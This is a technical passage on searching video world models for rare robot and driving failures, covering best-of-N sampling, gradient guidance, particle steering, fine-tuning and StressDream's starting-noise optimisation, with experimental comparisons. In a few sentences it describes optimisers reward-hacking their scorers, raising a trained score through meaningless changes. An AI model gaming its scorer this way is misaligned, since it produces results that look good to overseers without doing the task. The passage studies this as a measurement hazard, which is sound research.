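The simplest inner search for a fixed plan is best-of-$N$ sampling, which generates $N$ clips and keeps the one with the highest score. It needs no gradients, works with any scoring method (including a person watching the clips), and can generate the clips in parallel on separate chips. Every clip is an ordinary draw from the model, so the tester can also estimate the probability of failure from the fraction of all $N$ clips that fail.

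A variant approximates the tilted distribution by picking clips at random with weights $\exp(C/a)$. If one clip in four shows a spill and $a = 0.5$, the weights are 1, 1, 1 and 7.4, so the clip with the spill has a 71% chance of being picked. If none of the four shows a spill, this method can't select one, whatever the weights.

The number of clips needed therefore grows in proportion to the failure's rarity, and under the min-max formula the tester has to repeat the search for every plan. Comparing ten plans with 20 Vista clips each takes three to seven hours on one chip. Seo and colleagues generated 40 random clips for each of five rare driving events, such as a pedestrian crossing or a collision. The best of these matched the event descriptions less well than clips made by optimising the starting noise for 20 steps. Five events are too few to say how large the difference usually is.

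Selection also favours defective clips that score well. If 1% of clips show a real spill and another 1% have a rendering fault that meets the criterion for a spill, about half of the selected failures will be false.

Yu, Sanokowski and Khadiv (2026), in *Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies*, measured a similar effect in robot policies that generate short action sequences. They wanted sequences that were rare but still within the policy's range, which they defined as those with rarity scores between the 90th and 98.5th percentiles of ordinary samples. A best-of-$K$ method raised the share of such sequences from 5% to 55%, but it also raised the share beyond the 98.5th percentile, which they classed as out-of-distribution, from 1% to 8%.

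### Adding gradients during denoising

Best-of-$N$ uses most of its computation on clips that are then discarded. Classifier guidance instead tries to steer a single clip toward the failure by changing the predicted noise at each denoising step in the direction that raises the criterion's value.

To sample the tilted distribution exactly, the sampler would need the gradient of

$$h(x^\tau) = \ln \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{C(x^0)}{a}\right) \,\middle|\, x^\tau\right]$$

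The expectation covers every finished video $x^0$ that could have produced the half-finished $x^\tau$. Estimating it directly would take many complete generations at each step. The usual shortcut scores only $\hat{x}$, the denoiser's current estimate of the clean video, and adjusts the predicted noise to match:

$$g_\theta' = g_\theta - \frac{\sigma^\tau}{a}\, \nabla_{x^\tau} C(\hat{x})$$

The problem is that $\hat{x}$ is an average of possible futures, and the score of an average can differ a lot from the scores of the futures themselves. In the two-outcome example, let $C$ rise evenly from 0 at the safe future (+1) to 1 at the failure (−1), and set $a = 0.25$. The table shows how one guidance step changes the estimate at two points during generation:

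| Chance of failure, given the half-finished value | Estimate without steering | With the exact gradient | With the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | −0.72 | 0.08 |
| 90% | −0.80 | −1.00 | −1.52 |

While failure still looks unlikely, the shortcut pushes less than half as hard as it should. Once failure is almost certain, it pushes nearly four times too hard and moves the estimate past both possible futures. In a video, this overshoot could appear as distorted objects or impossible motion.

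A yes-or-no criterion would be even worse. At the start of generation, every estimate is 0.8, which counts as safe, and small changes to the noise don't change that. The gradient is therefore zero and can't steer sampling.

Seo and colleagues tested guidance with a further shortcut, treating the predicted noise as fixed when calculating the gradient to avoid differentiating through the denoising network. In their simulated car with unreliable steering, guidance produced many false alarms, in which the generated car entered the forbidden circle under action sequences that could not have taken it there. The generated images were also further from the training data, scoring 194 on a distance measure compared with 167 for ordinary samples. A check on the starting noise alone would have missed the problem, because guidance doesn't change that noise.

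### Moving a population of samples

Particle methods combine the random draws of best-of-$N$ with early scoring. They generate several clips together and repeatedly replace unpromising half-finished clips with copies of promising ones. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, call their version Feynman-Kac steering, and call each half-finished sample a particle. It works as follows:

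1. Start $k$ particles from independent noise and denoise them for some steps.
2. Estimate the clean version of each particle and score it.
3. Draw $k$ new particles from the old ones, with probabilities that depend on the scores. Some particles disappear and others are copied.
4. Continue denoising with fresh random noise, and repeat until the samples are finished.

Suppose four half-finished clips of the coffee bag score 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60. With $a = 0.25$ and weights $\exp(C/a)$, the last clip has 74% of the total weight, so about three of the next four particles will be copies of it.

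Step 4 needs the fresh noise because, with the deterministic sampler described for Vista, identical copies would produce identical videos. *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025), which adapts the method to flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, allows either deterministic or random steps, but only random steps make the copies differ.

If the particles used the full weight $\exp(C/a)$ at every round, they would count the same score many times. Singhal and colleagues therefore choose factors $G_\tau$, called potentials, whose product over the whole run equals the intended tilt. One option is to reward only the change since the last round:

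$$G_\tau = \exp\!\left(\frac{C(\hat{x}^\tau) - C(\hat{x}^{\text{prev}})}{a}\right)$$

Multiplying these factors together cancels all the intermediate scores, so an inaccurate early estimate can waste particles but does not change the final target. With correct weights, the samples approach the tilted distribution as the number of particles grows, whereas plain guidance remains biased however many clips one generates.

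With few particles, the method can still discard a clip that would have ended in failure because its early estimate was too low. In the two-outcome example, the starting value of −1.5 ended in failure, but its estimate was still 0.28 when $\alpha$ had reached 0.6. Likewise, a small spill might become visible only late in denoising, after the method has discarded the clips that would have shown it. Copying also reduces variety, since every finished clip may come from the same few early particles. Singhal and colleagues found that another potential, which favours the highest score a particle has reached so far, gave better results on their image tests but less varied images.

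They compared several methods on the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5. The steering criterion was ImageReward, a network that predicts which images people will prefer. They did not steer with GenEval, a separate test of whether images match their prompts.

| Method | Time per run | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 2.4 s | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Gradient guidance | 20 s | 0.67 | 0.45 |
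| Four particles | 8.1 s | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Four particles with gradients | 55 s | 1.29 | 0.56 |

Gradient guidance more than tripled the score it was designed to raise but barely changed the independent score, which may be a mild case of reward hacking. The particle results are for the best of four finished images, so part of their advantage comes from selection. Keeping the best of four images sampled without steering gave most of the improvement, with a GenEval score of 0.52.

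The benefit can be much larger for rare outcomes. In a text diffusion model that produced toxic text 0.3% of the time, using eight particles raised the rate to 65%, whereas eight independent samples would include at least one toxic text only about 2% of the time. These experiments did not include video, and toxic wording may be easier to recognise in a half-finished text than three loose beans are in a half-finished video.

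For video, *Inference-Time Text-to-Video Alignment with Diffusion Latent Beam Search* (2025) uses a related method. It tries several random continuations of each partly denoised video and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. To reduce the error of one-step estimates, it looks ahead to estimate how each candidate will turn out. This kind of beam search is designed to maximise the score, not to keep samples in proportion to their weights, so an outcome's frequency among the videos it keeps is a poor guide to its probability.

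Yu and colleagues combine gradients with particles. They push each particle with a gradient, give it a weight that corrects for the bias of plain guidance, and then resample the finished particles by weight. In the robot-policy test, 59% of their samples were in the desired rare range and none were out-of-distribution. The best-of-$K$ method had slightly fewer samples in that range and clearly more out-of-distribution. However, the test used short action sequences, which have far fewer dimensions than video. The weights can also help estimate how probable a failure was before steering, if the particles cover it well enough.

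### Fine-tuning the generator

All the methods above repeat their extra work for each new scene. Fine-tuning does the work once, by training the generator itself to produce high-scoring videos. One version of the objective is

$$\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[C(x)] - a\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where $q$ is the new model's distribution and $p$ the original's. The exact solution is the tilted distribution, so $a$ is also the price the new model pays for departing from the old one. After training, a steered video takes no longer to generate than an ordinary one.

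The trained model may end up far from this solution, partly because the penalty can require density estimates, which are hard to compute for video. Some methods leave out the penalty, so the model can produce a narrow range of high-scoring samples. Training also takes a lot of compute, and the resulting model serves only one criterion, so one fine-tuned to show spilled coffee would be little use for finding dropped knives.

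Fine-tuning doesn't always work better than steering. Singhal and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that other researchers had fine-tuned using a VLM's judgement of how well images matched their prompts. It scored 0.437 on GenEval, while the original model scored 0.441 without steering and 0.549 when steered with four particles. The two approaches can also be combined. Steering with four particles raised the score of another fine-tuned model, SDXL-DPO, from 0.58 to 0.68.

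Training on accident videos, as the Wisconsin researchers did, teaches the model what crashes look like and when they happen, but doesn't reward it for showing one. After such training, Seo and colleagues steered Vista and Ctrl-World by optimising only the starting noise.

### Costs and lost probabilities

In every row of the table except the one on action search, the tester wants a failure for one scene and one plan. The last column shows whether the tester can still determine how probable the failure was under the original model.

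| Method | Main cost | Needs the criterion's gradient? | Can the original probability be recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed conditions | One generation | No | Only with a separate estimate of how likely the conditions are |
| Adversarial action search | Training the adversary, plus a real outcome for every attempt | No | Not from the search, which selects actions; ordinary sampling still works for any one action |
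| Best-of-$N$ | $N$ generations and $N$ scores | No | Yes, by counting failures among all $N$ clips |
| Guidance during denoising | One generation, with a gradient at every step | Yes | Not without correction weights |
| Feynman-Kac steering | $k$ generations, with scoring along the way | No, though gradients can help | In principle, from the weights, with enough particles |
| Latent beam search | Several candidates at each search step | No | No |
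| Fine-tuning | A training run for each criterion, then one generation per video | Depends on the training method | Only by comparing densities with the original model, which is very expensive for video |

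## How does optimising the starting noise work?

Noise optimisation comes from image generation. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) and *D-Flow* (Ben-Hamu, Puny and colleagues, 2024) generate an image, score it, and follow the score's gradient back through the denoising steps to find a better starting noise. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) uses image models that need only one denoising step and takes 20 to 50 seconds per image, while D-Flow can take up to 40 minutes.

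With StressDream, Seo and colleagues apply the idea to video world models. They keep the network, the history and the planned actions fixed and change only the starting noise $\epsilon$. For each plan, the search tries to maximise

$$C\big(f_\theta(\epsilon, \mathbf{o}^{\text{hist}}, \mathbf{a})\big) - \lambda_1 P_{\text{norm}}(\epsilon) - \lambda_2 P_{\text{iso}}(\epsilon) - \lambda_3 P_{\text{spec}}(\epsilon)$$

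As before, $C$ is the criterion. The three penalties $P$ grow when the noise stops looking like a random draw, and the constants $\lambda$ set how much each penalty counts.

### Asking a VLM whether the beans spilled

The score comes from a vision-language model (VLM), which answers text questions about video. For the open coffee bag, the question is "Is the coffee bean spilled?", followed by an instruction to answer with one word. The VLM doesn't need to write the answer. Before it writes a word, it computes a probability for every possible next word, and the criterion compares two of them:

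$$C(\mathbf{o}) = \log p(\text{yes} \mid \mathbf{o}, \ell) - \log p(\text{no} \mid \mathbf{o}, \ell)$$

Here $\ell$ is the question. The score is about −3.9 if "yes" has a probability of 2% and "no" has 98%, and zero if they are equally likely.

The logarithms help most at the start of a search, when the video usually shows no spill. If the VLM gives "no" a probability of 99.9%, the gradient of the plain probability of "yes" is about a thousand times smaller than the gradient of the log difference, so it would provide almost no guidance for the search.

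Some of the questions are about success. In the block-stacking task, the VLM is asked whether the two blocks are stacked. The answer "no" then means failure, so the two terms must be swapped.

Driving and manipulation needed different VLMs. Many driving events depend on how positions change over time, such as whether the car ahead is pulling away. Seo and colleagues found that the standard models in Qwen, a family of open VLMs, were less reliable on driving scenes. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model with extra training on driving videos, along with X-CLIP, which turns videos and sentences into vectors that it can compare. X-CLIP doesn't answer questions, so its score compares the video $\mathbf{o}$ with a sentence $\ell_+$ that describes the event and a sentence $\ell_-$ that denies it:

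$$C(\mathbf{o}) = \text{sim}(\mathbf{o}, \ell_+) - \text{sim}(\mathbf{o}, \ell_-)$$

where sim is the cosine similarity of the vectors. For a collision, the sentences state that the car with the camera does or does not collide with another vehicle. In one check, both models gave correctly ordered scores to three generated videos in which the distance to a truck grew, stayed the same or shrank.

X-CLIP worked less well on tabletop scenes, so they used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL for the robot arm. This model receives five frames from all three cameras at once. It was much worse at detecting failures with only one camera view, perhaps because the gripper or the bag can hide what happened.

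The method needs the gradient of the score, which rules out commercial VLMs that return only an answer. Tang, Peng and colleagues describe how to estimate this gradient for images by generating several from slightly altered noise and comparing their scores. Doing the same with Vista would make each step much slower, because each step would require generating several videos.

One could also train a small spill detector, but a search can exploit its errors and raise its score through meaningless changes to the picture. Seo and colleagues found that general VLMs were more robust to this reward hacking, though not immune.

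### Random noise lies in a thin shell

The search has to stay among noise vectors like those in the denoiser's training. In high dimensions, almost all random Gaussian vectors have nearly the same length. The squared length is a sum over the $D$ noise values:

$$\lVert \epsilon \rVert^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{D} \epsilon_j^2$$

Each term has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the sum has a mean of $D$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2D}$. For Vista, the sum is 921,600, give or take 1,358, and its square root, the vector's length, is 960, give or take about 0.7. For Ctrl-World, which has 57,600 values, the length is 240, again give or take about 0.7. The vectors therefore lie in a thin shell of radius $\sqrt{D}$, whose thickness hardly depends on the number of dimensions.

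This is consistent with a Gaussian being densest at zero, as a biased coin illustrates. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. Nobody will ever see that sequence, because there are so many more sequences with about 600 heads.

For Gaussian noise, the density at distance $r$ from zero is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$, while the volume of a thin shell at that distance is proportional to $r^{D-1}$. For Vista, moving from radius 960 to 480 multiplies the density by $e^{345{,}600}$ but divides the volume by about $e^{638{,}800}$. The inner shell therefore has about $e^{-293{,}200}$ times the probability of the outer one, and regions nearer to zero have even less.

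Nearly all draws fall in a region called the typical set. Outside it, the denoiser receives inputs unlike any it has trained on. In an example from Seo and colleagues, such noise led to videos in which people blurred or turned into vehicles. Tang, Peng and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they optimised the noise for an image of a black duck to make the picture brighter, and the duck was white after 50 steps.

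### The three penalties

The norm penalty keeps the vector in the shell:

$$P_{\text{norm}} = \left(\lVert \epsilon \rVert - \sqrt{D}\right)^2$$

The length penalty is large when the noise is too strong or too weak overall. It averages about 0.5 for random draws. Making every value in Vista's noise 1% larger adds 9.6 to the length and raises the penalty to about 92. Ben-Hamu and colleagues and Eyring and colleagues also controlled the length, by maximising the log-density of the length, $(D-1)\ln r - r^2/2$. Near its peak, this is nearly equal to $-(r-\sqrt{D})^2$ plus a constant, so the two penalties have almost the same effect.

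A vector can have the right length and still be very unusual. For example, a few values could be huge and the rest zero. The isotropy penalty catches this by shuffling all the noise values and cutting them into $m$ blocks $b_1, \dots, b_m$ of $k$ values each. It then compares the blocks' average products with what independent Gaussian values would give:

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i b_i^\top, \qquad P_{\text{iso}} = \frac{1}{k}\left\lVert \hat\Sigma - I \right\rVert_F^2$$

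The diagonal of $\hat\Sigma$ contains the average squared value at each position in the block, which should be close to 1. The other entries contain the average product of the values at two positions, which should be close to 0. The subscript $F$ means the penalty sums the squares of all the differences. Seo and colleagues use 1,000 random shuffles. They adapted the test from Tang, Peng and colleagues, who found that blocks of two values worked well for images.

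Random noise split into $m$ blocks of $k$ values has an expected isotropy penalty of $(k+1)/m$, which is small only when there are many more blocks than values per block. Vista's noise makes 4,800 blocks of 192 values, so its expected penalty is about 0.04. Ctrl-World's noise makes only 240 blocks of 240 values, so its expected penalty is about 1, and an optimiser could lower it by making the noise more regular than a random draw. The weight $\lambda_2$ is a hundred times smaller for Ctrl-World, which limits this effect.

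Shuffling also discards the position of each value. If someone sorted the noise so that it rose smoothly from the top of each frame to the bottom, the norm penalty would stay the same and the isotropy penalty would barely change. The third penalty catches such patterns by applying a Fourier transform, which splits each slice of the noise (one latent channel of one frame) into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies correspond to broad, smooth patches and high frequencies to fine ripples. With $\hat p_b$ for the average power in frequency bin $b$ and $\bar p$ for the mean over all $B$ bins,

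$$P_{\text{spec}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} (\hat p_b - \bar p)^2$$

Random noise has about the same power at every frequency, so its penalty is close to zero. If four frequency bins have powers of 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.75.

Each penalty detects a defect that the other two can miss. The table gives approximate values for Vista, whose noise has 100 slices of 9,216 values each.

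| Noise vector | Norm penalty | Isotropy penalty | Spectral penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0.5 | 0.04 | Near 0 |
| Random draw with every value 1% larger | 92 | 0.04 | Near 0 |
| One value of 96 in each slice, zeros elsewhere | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Random draw, sorted within each slice | 0.5 | 0.04 | Large |

All three penalties measure only the noise, and, as *MIRA* (2025) argues, keeping the noise close does not guarantee that the resulting images stay close.

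### A gradient through 50 denoising steps

Improving the noise requires knowing how a small change to it would affect the VLM's score. The score's gradient first runs back through the VLM and the video decoder to the finished clip in latent form, $x^0$. This gives $\nabla_{x^0} C$, the direction in which the finished latents should change. By the chain rule, each of the 50 denoising steps between the noise and the clip then contributes one matrix:

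$$\nabla_\epsilon C = (A^{50})^\top \cdots (A^2)^\top (A^1)^\top \, \nabla_{x^0} C$$

$$A^\tau = \frac{\alpha^{\tau-1}}{\alpha^\tau} I + \left(\sigma^{\tau-1} - \frac{\alpha^{\tau-1}}{\alpha^\tau}\sigma^\tau\right) J^\tau$$

The second line comes from differentiating the sampler's update equations. $J^\tau$ is the denoiser's Jacobian, a matrix that lists how much each predicted noise value changes with each input value. For Vista, it is 921,600 by 921,600. Software can multiply by such a matrix without constructing it, but this requires the network's intermediate results from every step. Seo and colleagues found this impractical for Vista on an H100 with 80 GB of memory, even when the software recomputed some of those results to save memory.

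StressDream therefore assumes that each Jacobian is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, $J^\tau \approx \rho^\tau I$. This would mean that each predicted noise value depends only on the input at the same position, and equally strongly at every position. Each $A^\tau$ then shrinks to a single number. For a step from $\alpha = 0.8$ to $\alpha = 0.9$ with $\rho = 1$, for instance, the number is about 0.89. The product of all 50 numbers is a constant $\beta$, so

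$$\nabla_\epsilon C \approx \beta\, \nabla_{x^0} C$$

If raising one latent value in the finished clip would make a spill look more likely, the method raises the noise value at the same position in the same frame. It doesn't differentiate through the denoiser. The user chooses the value of $\beta$.

The evidence for the assumption comes from *A Noise is Worth Diffusion Guidance* (2024), which plotted a 500-by-500 section of an image model's Jacobian. The section looked close to a multiple of the identity except near the end of denoising, where it has little effect on the gradient. Optimisation also converged faster and gave sharper images when it ignored the Jacobians than when it used the full gradient.

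The plot is weaker support than it seems, though. When a clip is mostly noise, the denoiser can predict the noise fairly well by copying its input, which gives a Jacobian close to a multiple of the identity. If it only copied, the starting noise would not affect the clip's content. The starting noise affects the content through the denoiser's departures from copying, which may look small in a plot.

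A result from Ben-Hamu and colleagues shows what the shortcut leaves out. For an ideal denoiser, the estimate $\hat{x}$ of the clean clip changes with the noisy clip according to

$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}}{\partial x^\tau} = \frac{\alpha^\tau}{(\sigma^\tau)^2}\, \text{Cov}(x^0 \mid x^\tau)$$

The covariance describes how the possible clean clips vary. When a bean rolls across a table, many latent values change together, and the full gradient favours such joint changes over changes to isolated values. Ben-Hamu and colleagues argue that this keeps the search close to realistic images. The shortcut skips this filtering and relies on the next run of the denoiser to turn the altered noise into a coherent video, and on the penalties to keep the noise typical.

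### When the full gradient failed

Ctrl-World is small enough for the full gradient to fit on an H100, so Seo and colleagues compared it with the shortcut. Only the shortcut raised the VLM score. They suggest that rounding errors over 50 steps may make the full gradient inaccurate or shrink it towards zero. The denoiser also usually runs at lower numerical precision than the VLM's gradient calculation, which they say may degrade the gradient further.

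The earlier example with two outcomes suggests that the shortcut may also work where the full gradient is zero. In that example, starting values below −1.28 lead to failure (−1) and all others to safety (+1). From a start of −1.0, a tiny change to the noise still gives exactly +1, so the full gradient is zero even with perfect arithmetic. The shortcut instead uses the direction in which changing the finished future would raise the score. That direction is down, towards −1, so the shortcut moves the noise down too, and after enough small steps the noise passes −1.28.

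This works because, in the example, lower noise always leads to a lower or equal outcome. Nothing guarantees a similar relationship between noise values and latent values in a video of a coffee bag. Real clips also vary within each outcome, so their full gradient wouldn't be exactly zero, but following it might only produce a slightly different clip of the bag landing intact.

Seo and colleagues used the full gradient for a simulated car with unreliable steering. Their model has only 1,024 noise values and five denoising steps.

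### The algorithm

For one scene and one plan, the search runs as follows:

1. Draw the starting noise $\epsilon_0$ at random from the Gaussian.
2. Generate a video from the current noise $\epsilon_i$, using all 50 denoising steps.
3. Score the video with the VLM, and keep the video if its score is the highest so far.
4. Calculate the gradient of the score with respect to the finished latents and multiply it by $\beta$. Add the gradient of the penalty terms, including their minus signs and weights.
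5. Limit every entry of the total to between −0.3 and 0.3. Then, if the total is longer than 1, scale it down to length 1.
6. Add the result, multiplied by the step size $\eta$, to the noise.
7. If the new noise vector's length differs from $\sqrt{D}$ by more than 3, rescale the vector to length $\sqrt{D}$.
8. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of videos is complete, then output the best one.

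| Setting | Vista | Ctrl-World |
|---|---|---|
| Videos per search | 20 | 10 |
| Step size $\eta$ | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient constant $\beta$ | 300 | 100 |
| Norm weight $\lambda_1$ | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Isotropy weight $\lambda_2$ | 10 | 0.1 |
| Spectral weight $\lambda_3$ | 100 | 100 |
| Values per block $k$ | 192 | 240 |
| Classifier-free guidance scale | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The length limit in step 5 applies to the sum of the VLM and penalty gradients. When the sum is longer than 1, raising $\beta$ makes the step point more towards the event and less towards typical noise, without making it longer. For Vista, the norm penalty's gradient has length $2\lambda_1 = 1$ when the vector is 1 away from the shell, so it competes strongly with the VLM's gradient well before the hard limit of 3.

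Over 99.99% of random draws fall within that limit, because it is more than four standard deviations from the shell's radius. Seo and colleagues also leave out momentum, which adds part of the previous updates to each new one, because the accumulated updates could easily push the noise out of the typical set.

The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring video because the score can fall from one step to the next. The first video comes from unaltered random noise, so the output never scores lower than that ordinary sample. The last noise update has no effect because the algorithm stops before generating a video from it.

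The search stays close to its starting point. Each update moves the noise by at most 1, so the 19 useful updates for Vista can move it by at most 19 in total, apart from any rescaling in step 7. Two random noise vectors are typically $\sqrt{2D} \approx 1{,}358$ apart. Seo and colleagues describe the method as local refinement and suggest combining it with best-of-$N$ sampling to choose a promising starting point.

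Guidance also stays on throughout, so the search explores the futures of the guided sampler, whose odds can differ from those the model learned.

### What a search costs

One Vista video takes one to two minutes on an H100, and a search with 20 steps takes about 30 minutes. Generating the videos accounts for most of that. Let $t_d$ be the time for one denoising step and $t_v$ the time for one VLM evaluation. For $N$ videos with $K$ denoising steps each, Seo and colleagues give these approximate costs:

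| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Best-of-$N$ | $N(K t_d + t_v)$ |
| StressDream | $N(K t_d + 2t_v)$ |
| StressDream with the full gradient | $N(2K t_d + 2t_v)$ |

Compared with best-of-$N$, StressDream adds only a backward pass through the VLM for each video. But it can't generate its videos in parallel as best-of-$N$ can, because it has to finish each video before choosing the next noise vector. Extra chips therefore help only with running separate searches.

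A faster world model would shorten every optimisation step, and one with few denoising steps might make the full gradient practical to compute. Distilled models offer this speed, but they can lose the rare outcomes that the search is meant to find. Another option is to train a network to produce suitable noise directly for a fixed type of failure, although it is still difficult to keep the network's output inside the typical set.

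Longer manipulation videos take more generations to search. Ctrl-World generates one second at a time, so searching a ten-second motion with ten videos per one-second window takes 100 generations. StressDream optimises the windows in order, although the best result would require optimising all their noise vectors together. The VLM also scores only the five frames of the current window. The search can therefore miss a spill that depends on the bag slipping slightly in the gripper several seconds earlier, because a slip without a spill doesn't raise the score.

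## Does noise optimisation find real failures or invent them?

When StressDream produces a video of a spill, a high VLM score doesn't show that the spill could really have happened, because the search was built to raise that score. Checking whether it could have happened requires outside information. In a simulation, one can run the same actions thousands of times and see whether a spill occurs. On a real robot or road, there is usually only one recorded outcome, which can prove that a failure was possible but can't rule one out.

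### A car with unreliable steering

Seo and colleagues ran their most informative test on the simulated car whose steering reverses with probability 0.2 at each step. The car drives at one metre per second, with a step every 0.05 seconds, and fails if it enters a circle of radius 0.25 metres at the centre of the arena. With $x$ and $y$ for its position in metres, the safety score is

$$x^2 + y^2 - 0.25^2$$

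which is negative inside the circle. The researchers trained a small diffusion world model on 4,000 random drives, along with a network that estimates the safety score from the generated image. The search lowers this estimate, so the test involves no VLM.

They then drew 5,000 random combinations of a starting position and an action sequence, and simulated each 10,000 times with the true steering rule. If the car entered the circle in any run, they labelled the sequence as able to fail. The world model received only the first image and the actions. A method flagged a sequence if the estimated safety score fell below zero at any point in the generated drive.

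According to the project's web page, *Naughty Dubins Car*, 2,147 of the 5,000 sequences could fail and 2,853 were labelled safe. With ten optimisation steps, StressDream flagged 88.8% of the sequences that could fail (about 1,907) and 7.2% of the safe ones (about 205), so roughly nine flags in ten were right. The page gives the chance of a steering reversal as 0.4, but the paper gives it as 0.2. The other settings match, so one of the two figures is probably a mistake.

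A single random draw and the best of ten draws rarely raised false alarms, but they missed many more of the possible failures than the full StressDream method. Guidance during denoising detected only slightly more failures than full StressDream and raised many false alarms. StressDream without its three penalties gave similar results to guidance.

The labelling rule explains part of the gap between StressDream and random sampling. A sequence that leads to failure once in 1,000 drives will almost certainly be labelled as able to fail, yet ten draws from a perfect world model would have only about a 1% chance of including a failure. Steering is meant to find such cases, but the flag is the same whether the car fails in half of all drives or in one out of thousands.

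The "safe" label means only that no failure appeared in 10,000 runs. A sequence that fails once in 10,000 drives has a 37% chance of being labelled safe. If the car can reach the circle only by turning the wrong way 20 times in a row, the probability is $0.2^{20}$, or about $10^{-14}$, and no feasible number of runs would reveal it. Some of the 205 false alarms may therefore be real possibilities, but a warning about an event that unlikely is about as useless as a false alarm to someone choosing between plans.

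The network that estimates the safety score could also cause false alarms, because the search lowers the same estimate that is used to flag sequences. If the search could easily produce falsely low estimates, it would do so on safe sequences too, and the 7.2% limits how often that can have happened.

### Comparing the worst and best cases

The true dynamics also indicate how unsafe a generated drive should be able to get. Seo and colleagues averaged the lowest safety score from each generated drive and compared the result with the lowest scores in the real simulations. StressDream's average was close to the real one. Guidance and the version without penalties scored lower, meaning their generated cars came closer to the centre of the circle than the real dynamics allowed.

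A second test reversed the search to look for the safest possible drive. StressDream again stayed within the limit set by the simulations, while guidance and the version without penalties produced drives that were too safe. This test matters because a method that made every drive look dangerous could do well on the failure test, but nothing would keep it within the upper limit too. Both comparisons use averages, though, so some drives could exceed the limit while others fall short of it.

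A separate score measures how unusual the generated images are. It uses another network, trained on the encoded training images. Given an image code $z$ and random Gaussian noise $w$, this network $q$ learns to predict the direction $w - z$ from any point on the line between them. The OOD score of a generated image is

$$s = \lVert z + q(z, 0) \rVert^2$$

where the 0 means that no noise has been mixed in yet.

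| Method | OOD score |
|---|---|
| One random draw | 167.1 |
| Best of ten draws | 167.4 |
| StressDream | 171.7 |
| StressDream without the spectral penalty | 172.2 |
| StressDream without the isotropy penalty | 187.3 |
| Guidance during denoising | 194.5 |
| StressDream without the norm penalty | 206.1 |
| StressDream without any penalty | 696.6 |

Seo and colleagues treat the score as an estimate of how probable an image is, but the formula supports a more modest reading, that the score measures the network's prediction error. With no noise mixed in, the network has no information about $w$, which averages zero, so its best prediction is $-z$. A perfect network would therefore give every familiar image a score of zero. The score of 167 for ordinary samples must come from the network's errors, which tend to grow on unfamiliar images. So the differences between scores in the table are informative,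 but the absolute values mean little.

Removing any one penalty adds at most 35 points to the score, but removing all three adds 525, so the penalties partly substitute for each other. The spectral penalty makes almost no difference here. It may matter more for Vista, whose 72 by 128 noise grid for each frame leaves more room for smooth patterns than the car model's 16 by 16 grid.

Each frame is also scored separately, so a car that jumped across the arena into the circle could get a normal score in every frame, even though the movement would be impossible. The false-alarm rate is better evidence against such jumps than this score.

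### Driving events that really happened

The car test omits the VLM and the shortcut that avoids differentiating through the denoiser. The method needs both for the large models, and the driving experiments include them.

Seo and colleagues collected 100 clips from a large NVIDIA driving dataset, covering eight kinds of event, such as a pedestrian or cyclist crossing, another car merging, a traffic light changing, or the car ahead ignoring a stop sign. They found the clips by searching written descriptions, and people then confirmed each event and marked when it happened. Generation started 2.5 seconds before each event so that the event fell within the length of one Vista video. Another 200 clips came from a collection of dashcam collisions.

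The models that scored the results were not the ones that guided the search. *WorldModelBench*, a benchmark for generated video, rates how well a clip follows its text description from 0 to 3, its physics from 0 to 5 and its common sense from 0 to 2. Google's Gemini 3.0 also rated how well each video followed its description, from 0 to 10, with instructions to ignore blur and flicker. On both ratings of how well the video followed its description, StressDream's videos scored higher than the best of an equal number of random samples. Gemini also judged the comparison on five rare events, in which StressDream beat 40 random samples.

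Using different judges makes it less likely that the search merely exploited a quirk of one VLM. However, these judges are also VLMs and may share some of its weaknesses. People judged the robot videos, but Seo and colleagues relied on automatic scores for driving.

Video quality fell somewhat as the search went on. The physics and common-sense scores declined in later steps, and so did measures that don't use a VLM, such as whether objects keep their texture and whether the apparent depth of the scene stays stable. The three penalties reduced this decline but did not remove it, and without them the match with the description got worse too. Since the VLM's score rises on average throughout the search, the clip that StressDream returns will often come from the later steps, where quality has already dropped.

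In all of these clips, the event named in the prompt had really happened. The test therefore measures how well StressDream finds a known event, but it doesn't provide a false-alarm rate. Someone testing a new plan wouldn't know which event to ask about. Trying nine questions at 30 minutes each would take four and a half hours per plan. If each question independently had the car test's 7.2% false-alarm rate, about half of all safe plans would receive at least one false warning.

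### Events that should not appear

Two sets of controls test for false alarms more directly. In the driving control, Seo and colleagues steered two versions of Vista towards a collision, the original and one they had trained further on collisions. The original's steered videos matched the description of a collision less well than random samples from the collision-trained version. In one example, the other vehicle disappeared instead of being hit.

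This shows that 20 optimisation steps can't easily create an event that the training data lacked. However, the original Vista can generate collisions. In the Wisconsin researchers' test, it did so in 9% of clips that began half a second before impact, although the rate may be much lower when clips begin earlier. StressDream searches only near its starting noise, so it may have missed the few collisions that the model could generate. A useful companion test would be to steer the collision-trained version on ordinary drives, where a crash is very unlikely, and count the crashes.

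In another example, the prompt called for the distance to the car ahead to shrink. In the steered video, the car ahead stays stopped while the camera car approaches. The distance would have shrunk faster if the car ahead had reversed, but that would be strange in normal traffic. Without the penalties, the search produced distorted vehicle shapes moving backwards.

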